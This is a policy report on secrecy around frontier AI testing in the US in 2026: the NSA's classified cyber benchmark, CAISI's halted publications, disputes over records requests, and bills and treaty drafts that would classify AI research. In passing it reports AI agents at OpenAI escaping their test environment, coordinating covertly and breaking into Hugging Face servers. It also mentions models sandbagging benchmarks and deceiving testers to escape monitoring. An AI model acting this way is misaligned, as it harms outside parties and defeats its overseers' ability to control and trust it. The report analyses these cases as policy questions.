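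According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon. None of these five comes from the Energy or Commerce Department.

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the appointment as putting a spy chief in charge of broad domestic technology and economic policy. It gives Clayton no new power to classify. He is not a career intelligence officer, and he went before the Senate for confirmation to the intelligence post only in July. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose main job is to make companies disclose information. That background is mildly encouraging if personal habits matter as much as some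 people think.

The task force's papers may fall outside the Freedom of Information Act even if they are unclassified. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to a Reagan-era task force of senior officials, led by the vice president, because it had no substantial authority of its own. A group that only coordinates and advises could claim the same treatment, though copies kept in Clayton's intelligence office would still be that office's records.

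The Department of Homeland Security is another candidate. A July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let it order emergency action against dangerous AI systems after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department has Top Secret authority and can run special access programs, so it would not need new secrecy powers for this role.

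### The ATOMIC Act

The Energy Department's best chance of a formal role is another bill from July 2026, the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. It would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI. National laboratories would test models for problems such as producing sensitive nuclear information, getting around safeguards and deceptive behavior, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Maloy, a Utah Republican.

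Deseret News reports that the bill would apply to companies that had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or had used an enormous amount of computing power. The bill defines advanced AI by a training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes giving help likely to serve someone trying to build a weapon illegally, losing control of nuclear material, and "scheming behavior" related to weapons or nuclear facilities.

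A model's "generation of restricted data" would be an incident too. That wording assumes that a model can produce Restricted Data, as Zhang and Henderson argued it can under the existing Act. Because officials can't tell uncleared people which nuclear answers are right, a developer might learn that its model had caused an incident without learning which answer was responsible.

A finding about scheming would be easier to release, since it need not contain any nuclear data. The Department of Energy's regulations forbid officials to use the Restricted Data classification to delay the release of information that bears solely on public health and safety. The rule was meant for hazards like radiation and contaminated groundwater, but a tester could reasonably cite it if a reviewer tried to hold back a report on a model that lied to its operators. The report could still be classified under the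 president's order.

The bill would not cover smaller companies. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest models would in effect test many smaller ones, because developers train the smaller models on the larger models' answers. That is only partly true, because a smaller model may copy a larger one's knowledge without its safeguards. A good test result for the larger model would then be weak evidence of what the smaller one might reveal.

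The bill also has little time. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

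## What happened when frontier AI testing was classified in 2026?

In May 2026 CAISI, the small Commerce Department center, was the main federal body testing AI models before release. It had just agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies the job of testing models' hacking ability and classified the test. Events over the next six months provide the best evidence so far of how a change of lead agency affects what outsiders can learn, although much of the account comes from unnamed officials.

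### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the White House order gave responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days to produce a secret test and a voluntary framework for companies.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

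It is unclear what the NSA director determines. Read strictly, the phrase refers only to the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean the director makes the final call on each model. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, thought the director also decided when to share results. The difference may matter little in practice, because an agency that sets a secret threshold and helps run the test will usually decide which models cross it.

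Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help them choose "trusted partners" who receive it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before a planned signing in May. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let laboratories comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

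Commerce's only role in section 3 is to be consulted, through the director of NIST, while the other agencies design the test and the framework. The order does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce about the determination, and it does not mention CAISI.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow because the order preserves every power the agencies already had. Ten days after the order, Commerce used its export powers against two Anthropic models. Developers also can't opt out of having their models classified. Christopher Koopman, who runs the nonprofit Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, so a company could in theory ignore it, but it would know that the NSA had judged its model a serious hacking tool.

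### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

The claim that officials silenced CAISI comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Amrith Ramkumar, published on June 9. As Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it, unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. The sources expected CAISI to continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman did not deny this, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

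Many later accounts repeat the Journal's story without adding evidence. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited it in a footnote to a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible." The letter shows that a senator from the president's party took the story seriously, but it does not confirm the story.

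Five months later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and has no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It is therefore well established that publication stopped, but the claim that the White House ordered it still depends on the Journal's anonymous sources, though the timing fits and the spokeswoman had a chance to dispute it. CAISI had published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as recently as May 1.

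In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained about a narrower omission. *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) cited reports that the center had stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The need to protect a cyber benchmark would not explain that omission.

Commerce kept some evaluation work. In July, NIST opened a separate platform that grades models in selected areas using its own data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). But CAISI was moving closer to the White House. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited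 The Information. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Nobody has suggested that anyone classified CAISI's reports. If the Journal was right, an instruction from the White House was enough to withhold them, without any secrecy power. This suggests that putting a civilian department in charge may not be enough to keep safety findings public.

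### A finished framework that officials would not release

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House confirmed this on August 3 but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Although the benchmark and threshold are classified, the framework is not, as Constantin noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

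The next day officials briefed industry on the framework. Microsoft attended, as did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already reviewed a draft. Three people familiar with the discussions said the government planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported.

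The public knows about the contents only from people who attended. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art." If that is right, the working definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on cyber ability alone. Models with published weights are exempt regardless of their cyber ability, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to them. Exempting these models makes practical sense because the framework depends on a company controlling who gets access and when, but it makes less sense as a security measure because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

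The vulnerability clearinghouse the order set up is almost as private. The White House announced it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports of software flaws, but did not name the companies involved or publish their terms.

### The lawsuit and the 132 pages

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser. It requested the text of the framework, the names of the participants, their terms, and the criteria for giving anyone access to a model. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds, so the government could not refuse by citing the secrecy of the test.

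The cyber director's office replied that it could not answer within the usual 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to send its request another way. Commerce and Treasury did not respond to the request for faster handling. On September 1 the group sued all four, arguing that the information would be out of date within weeks because each new model brings another secret review (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). It also asked for a preliminary injunction (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

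The science office then produced 132 pages sooner than expected, but officials had redacted almost all of the text. Marcus (2026) posted images of the pages in mid-September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides agreed that month on further releases, but in early November the cyber director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

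The law requires an agency to indicate which exemption justifies each deletion, but Marcus did not say which exemptions the science office had claimed. The exemption for classified information cannot cover a framework that officials call unclassified. The exemptions for internal deliberations and confidential business information would cover many of the drafts, emails and company submissions.

Neither of these last two fits the finished framework well. In a 1975 case involving the retailer Sears, Roebuck, the Supreme Court held that the exemption for deliberations does not protect the final decisions and policies an agency applies. The Act also requires agencies to publish general statements of policy in the Federal Register, and they may not use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. The government would probably reply that an offer companies are free to refuse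 is not a rule, but that argument gets weaker each time a company finds that it can't really refuse.

### What is classified and what is only withheld

Press accounts often call the whole arrangement secret, but much of the information has no classification marking that anyone has reported.

| Information | Status | Legal ground for secrecy | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | Executive Order 14409 and the general classification order | Officials; others if the agencies choose |
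| A model's score | Presumably classified, since it comes from a classified test | The same | Officials; the developer "as appropriate" |
| Framework text | Unclassified, unpublished | Needs an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act; in dispute | Companies that officials briefed |
| Names of participants and trusted partners | Unpublished | The same | Officials and, at least in part, the companies |
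| CAISI's evaluations since June | Unpublished | None known, only a reported instruction | CAISI and other agencies |
| The science office's 132 pages | Released, almost wholly redacted | Exemptions not publicly explained | Anyone, for the little that is legible |
| Government objections to unreleased models | Unannounced | None known, though the NSA's 1959 statute would let it refuse requests | Officials and the companies concerned |

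Only the first two rows depend on the classification system. The others depend on officials choosing not to publish, which a new president or a court order could change without declassifying anything.

A classified model score may cause the most trouble for a developer. If the NSA tells a company that its model crossed the threshold, the engineers who trained it need to know why, but many of them have no clearance. Hickok raises this possibility and adds that security staff at critical infrastructure companies could be defending networks against abilities they are not allowed to read about.

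### The NSA and unreleased models

On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime." He did not name the models or his sources, and said it was not entirely clear why officials kept this heavier oversight quiet.

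This is thin evidence for a large claim, but there are reasons to take it seriously. VandeHei approved of what he described, calling it "smart, proactive thinking," so his account does not read like a complaint planted by a company that had lost a dispute. The claim also fits with OpenAI's decision in June to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Similarly, the NSA privately asked for a pause in cryptography research, and the companies said nothing about it for months.

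It is unclear what "rejected" means here, since Section 3 gives the NSA no power to reject a model. Most likely, officials objected and the company gave way, perhaps with the export order against Anthropic in mind. If so, there may be no formal decision for a court to review, and a company that complained would have to explain why it had agreed. VandeHei also thought the NSA's hidden role had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead the new AI task force.

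### The case for a secret test run by the NSA

Even Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts the main argument for classifying the benchmark. A published test would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models to do badly on known questions to stay below the threshold. A good cyber test may also contain working attacks on real software, and publishing those would harm people who had nothing to do with AI.

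One argument for choosing the NSA was its technical skill. VandeHei wrote that it was the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to attack top models in testing and to handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its Maryland headquarters, many with tools the agency has never disclosed. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, also called the NSA's expertise world-class and warned that foreign governments might steal American technology or corrupt a model's training data.

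This argument has merit, but "only" is too strong. CAISI had been testing the leading companies' models for well over a year, and some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources, as reported by Gizmodo. The NSA's skill is a reason for it to run the tests, but has no bearing on whether CAISI may publish its own. Neither argument explains why the framework is secret. A document setting out how a company submits a model, how long the government keeps it and how officials choose trusted partners contains no exploits. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Officials may have wanted room to revise the terms privately with each company, which would be convenient for both sides.

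### The case against the secrecy

Critics on the left and the right object to the arrangement for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Adam Thierer, who opposes most regulation of AI, predicted a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the evaluation framework publicly "baffling" (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

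Developers outside the briefings cannot tell whether the framework applies to them. People in the industry told Semafor that some developers may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, which would leave the government testing only the companies it already knew. In September, more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings.

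The argument about large firms is somewhat overstated. If the framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, most small developers have nothing to comply with, and the delay falls on the big companies. The large laboratories' advantage is that they know the terms and, under the order, help the government choose the trusted partners. A bank that wants early access to the best defensive tools must therefore meet criteria it has never seen, while a laboratory that sells to the bank's competitors has a say in the choice.

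Outsiders also cannot check how good the tests are. Hickok points out that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. She doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, said oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned."

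The Protect Democracy complaint strengthens this criticism with a comparison. In July, AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what had failed. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, independent research organizations that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and how some 700 of them had joined the attack.

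OpenAI chose what to show the investigators, so the investigation was not a full audit. Even so, researchers at other laboratories learned far more from it than from anything the government has published about its own testing. They don't know whether the government tests for behavior like that of the OpenAI agents, which attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. A benchmark of cyber ability might miss this behavior because it measures how well a model hacks when told to.

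### Proposals to repair the order

The most detailed proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) by Mingyan Liu, would keep the benchmark classified but have someone other than the NSA check it. Liu argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

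These centers would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the government. Another center on Liu's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long worked for the NSA itself. Its mathematicians could find errors in a benchmark, but they would report them to a sponsor through classified channels. The public would learn that a second group had checked the benchmark, which has some value, but probably not what the group found.

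Liu's other proposal would help outsiders more. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A rural hospital or a small bank could see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over. The proposal would also restore Commerce's public role without requiring it to handle any part of the secret test.

In Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Conner described what outsiders still don't know, including who has access to the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. An allied government that tests American models before they reach its citizens would want to know that now. Publishing the framework would probably answer both questions without revealing any part of the benchmark.

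## Who has proposed classifying AI by statute, and how would it work?

The White House kept its 2026 testing arrangements from the public without a new law. Classifying a private laboratory's own research would be harder, because neither the president's classification order nor the Atomic Energy Act normally covers it. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the power to classify AI research as such, and that courts would expect Congress to grant that power clearly. The most detailed work on what such a law might contain comes from people who want AI development to slow down or stop. The more common reason given for secrecy is staying ahead of China, and the two aims lead to quite different laws.

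### Who wants it, and why

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes the idea, brought it to a wide audience in December 2024. He said on the podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had told him the government took whole areas of physics out of open research during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He did not name the officials. The administration never published such a proposal, and its later export rule on model weights did not cover the mathematics.

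Aschenbrenner's project, which he wanted partly to stay ahead of China, would rely on clearances and contracts to keep its researchers quiet, not on a law covering everyone else. If a university group found the same training method and posted it online, the project's secrecy would no longer protect that method.

A statute could close that gap. Mark and Scher examine one without endorsing it. It would require licenses to release models and allow AI research to be classified, on the reasoning that if chips are comparable to fissile material, algorithms are comparable to nuclear science. Officials at certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research even when the government had not funded it. The stated purposes are to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and to avoid handing valuable ones to rival countries.

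Their historical example supports secrecy. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results that might help Germany build a bomb, although no statute required them to. The most important result was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

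Aaron Scher also co-wrote the most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in human extinction. The paper drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Article VIII would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let people get more out of the permitted computing power.

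Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. An international office would label this research "controlled" or "prohibited." Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but prohibited research would have to stop, and governments would have to bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. The proposal cites the born secret rule, secret patents and export controls as precedents.

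The precedent is an imperfect fit. The United States keeps weapons data secret so that cleared people can go on using it, whereas under the draft nobody would have clearance to do prohibited research. The draft would not keep methods from China either. If a researcher stumbled on a restricted method, the national authorities would report it to the international office, where every member country has a representative, and China would receive everything the wider treaty body received. The draft would therefore give away the American lead that a senator might want a born secret rule for AI to preserve, and Scher and colleagues say so openly.

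*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how to enforce restrictions on AI research but leaves open which research to restrict. It catalogs 28 possible methods, including reviewing papers before publication, reviewing research plans in advance, and using AI systems to screen a laboratory's code for forbidden work. It also reports that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That much hardware costs roughly $250,000 at the prices in the draft treaty, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

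He guesses that making the research a crime would by itself cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A law against publishing would be easier to enforce than a law against research, because a paper is of little use to its author unless people can read it. A publishing ban would not stop a spy from copying the method before anyone writes the paper.

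### What a drafter would have to decide

Congress defined Restricted Data by naming physical things, bombs and fissile material, and a reader can usually tell from a paper's title whether it concerns them. Article VIII defines its category by effect, so it applies to a training method that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance." To find out whether a method meets that test, someone has to train a large model with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on measures of self-improvement and loss of control that do not yet exist.

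The law's scope also determines how many people it would bind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If the law also covered chip design and manufacture, it would affect companies with about a million employees, most of them outside the United States. A treaty might bind those people, but an American secrecy law mostly could not.

The hardest choice is whether information should be secret by default. Secrecy by default makes sense when a single paper could do irreversible harm, because officials cannot classify what they have not yet seen. But it makes authors responsible for recognizing secrets, and they may not know what they have found. If officials must designate each secret, authors know what is secret, but a paper may be online before any official looks at it. A middle course would require authors to submit certain papers before publication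 and leave them free to publish unless an official objected by a deadline. Cryptographers accepted roughly this arrangement from the NSA in the 1980s, but theirs was voluntary.

An agency would then have to define what the statute covers and update the definition as the field changes. Mark and Scher show that this would be slow under the ordinary rules. White House review of a significant regulation can take 90 days before an agency proposes it and 90 more before the agency makes it final, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from companies could take more than 200 days. They want Congress to waive these steps. That would speed up the agency, but it would also remove the stage at which outside researchers could point out that a definition would accidentally outlaw ordinary computer science research.

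A bill adding a clause on AI to the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data would be the quickest to write, but it would be a poor one. The Energy Department's classification officials, who know weapons physics, would decide which machine learning papers were dangerous. Every laboratory employee who worked with the new category would need a clearance from the department, and the Act's life sentence and lack of a time limit would also apply.

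Mark and Scher suggest deciding which findings to release through a continuous review like the Atomic Energy Act's, which has no deadline. A better rule would copy the 30-day limit for ruling on contractors' unforeseen discoveries, and would allow publication if officials missed the deadline. This would need many reviewers, given that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

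Article VIII expressly permits work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, but it has no clause for safety research. This is surprising because the drafters want a halt so that safety research can catch up. One reason may be that safety research is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped to make chatbots good enough to sell. Whether a safety exemption would have allowed that research would have depended on how broad the exemption was.

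The draft treaty leaves the details of penalties to each country but suggests they may need to be severe. A footnote raises the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Article IX is more useful. It would have each country set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and any default rule needs something like it. Otherwise, a graduate student who faces prison for holding a secret she never looked for would sensibly delete the files and tell nobody, and the government would learn nothing.

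How long a method should stay classified depends almost entirely on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to stay ahead of China, a method is worth hiding for perhaps two years, because by then rivals have probably found it or something better. Such a law could let every secret expire quickly unless an official renewed it. If the purpose is to halt development, an end date would defeat it, because an efficient method stays just as dangerous as it ages and chips keep getting cheaper.

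### A trial definition and four papers

The following definition borrows its breadth from the Atomic Energy Act and its test from Article VIII, and adds an exemption for safety:

> AI capability data means all data, whoever produces it, concerning methods of training general-purpose AI models that would significantly raise their capabilities or significantly reduce the computing power needed to train them. It does not include data that mainly serves to detect or correct dangerous behavior in a model.

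The definition is meant to cover a paper on a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. If a frontier laboratory has tested the method at full scale, the definition clearly covers the paper. If two graduate students have tested it only on a small model, nobody knows whether it does. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the students can't tell whether their method is a state secret or simply won't work at scale. Under a born secret rule, they would risk prison if they guessed wrong, and a cautious university would hold back every paper of this kind.

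The definition also misses techniques that can raise a finished model's capabilities without any change to its training, such as making it reason for longer before it answers. Writing "training or running" into the definition would cover these techniques, but it would also cover much of the routine engineering that makes chatbots cheaper to operate.

Honest reviewers could disagree about whether to pass an interpretability tool, which lets researchers see which internal parts of a model produce a given answer. The tool isn't a training method and mainly serves to find dangerous behavior, which should make it easy to pass. But "all data concerning" is broad enough to raise doubts about some of its findings. If researchers showed that a model hardly ever uses a third of its internal parts, an engineer would read that as advice on building a smaller and cheaper model, and an official could reasonably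 read it the same way. The result depends on how reviewers interpret the word "mainly".

The report of a model deceiving its testers is harder to classify if it explains the cause. The account of what the model did is safety data, which the exemption covers. Suppose researchers trace the deception to a new training step that also made the model much better at long tasks. The description of that step is AI capability data. If a reviewer cut it and released the rest, other laboratories would learn that a model had deceived its testers, but not whether their own training had the same fault. Extending the exemption to the training step would solve this problem, but then anyone could publish a capability result by attaching a safety finding to it.

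A scaling law is an equation that predicts how a model's errors fall as its size, its training text and the computing power spent on it increase. It may look like a plain measurement, but it can work as a recipe. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind used the approximation that training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

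operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The same computing power can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23. Chinchilla did better on most tests with nearly the same computing power.

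The trial definition would cover that paper, and an official trying to protect an American lead would be right to want it covered. But governments also rely on scaling laws. Bills and treaties set thresholds in arithmetic operations because the computing power used on a model is some indication of what it can do. If these laws were secret, outsiders could not judge whether a threshold was set at the right level.

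A scaling law can also describe a failure, such as a popular technique that stops helping once a model passes a certain size. The definition doesn't cover that finding because it isn't a method of raising capabilities, although knowing it could save a rival months of wasted effort. A definition limited to methods would also not have covered the graphite measurement that Szilard's colleagues withheld.

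Compulsory submission with a deadline is the approach to secrecy that handles these papers best, because a person looks at each one before the law applies. But most of an open scientific field would have to send its work to the government before publishing, including the great majority that no official would want to stop. An American court probably would not allow even this, since judges presume that the government may not block speech in advance.

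### What the bills before Congress would keep secret

The leading bills of late 2026 would mostly push companies to disclose more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no new category of secret information in any of the three.

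The secrecy clauses are easiest to see in the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. An analyst on the forum LessWrong called the bill "a visibility bill at heart" in *Congress moves at tech pace*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release date, including the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit with redactions.

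The developer, rather than a government classifier, would make those redactions. It could remove text to protect trade secrets, its security, public safety or national security. It would have to describe what it removed, give a reason, and send the full text to an official in the Commerce Department. This is close to the reverse of classification, since the government sees everything and the company decides what the public may read. The clause sets no expiry date for redactions, so a company that invoked national security could keep a test result from the public indefinitely without meeting any of the conditions that bind an official who classifies a document as Secret.

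A separate clause fits the arrangements that developed around the White House order. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality terms for security or national security reasons can postpone the public report until it releases the model without those terms, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department in the meantime. If only the military used a model, there might never be a public report on it.

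Developers would report some safety findings through a restricted channel. Under the July text, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident, and the department would have to limit access to the report to staff with "a specific need to know". Starting no later than January 2028, Congress would get an anonymized annual summary that combines the incident with other cases. Deception that testers deliberately provoked in an evaluation would not count as an incident, so it would go in the public report instead, subject to redaction.

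These reporting rules would not stop the company from publishing its own account of the incident, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. This is the main difference from the Atomic Energy Act, which threatens people with prison for disclosing restricted information. The FRONTIER Act would instead fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to report. The need-to-know rule would bind officials, but on its own it might not block a journalist's request for the reports. Since 2009, a new law has had to explicitly cite the relevant exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to keep records secret under it, and the section on reporting does not cite it.

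Obernolte does not formally support the revised FRONTIER Act. Of the other two bills, the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the administration's current practice into law. The government would then hold more unpublished information about companies, and the ordinary protection for confidential business information would probably cover much of it. Schiff, however, has argued publicly for openness. In September, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside the companies who would report risks and "ensure transparency" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

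The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the draft treaty's goal. Its sponsors announced an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. As they describe it, the bill would control what companies build but not what they publish, so a company barred from using a training method at full scale could still post it online. Scher and colleagues would see that as a serious gap, because their treaty restricts research to stop such methods from spreading.

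Two other bills have similar limits. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing inside the Energy Department, though the results would be born secret only if they concerned nuclear matters. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry. Such a ban would eventually raise the question of whether people may still publish instructions for building what they are forbidden to build, which Article VIII tries to answer.

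## Would a law classifying AI research survive in court?

The main obstacle to a law classifying AI research would be the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. Only one American court has squarely ruled on whether the government can stop people from publishing information that is born secret. In that case, a federal judge in Wisconsin let the government block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979. A lawyer defending the law would have to start with that ruling.

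### The hydrogen bomb article

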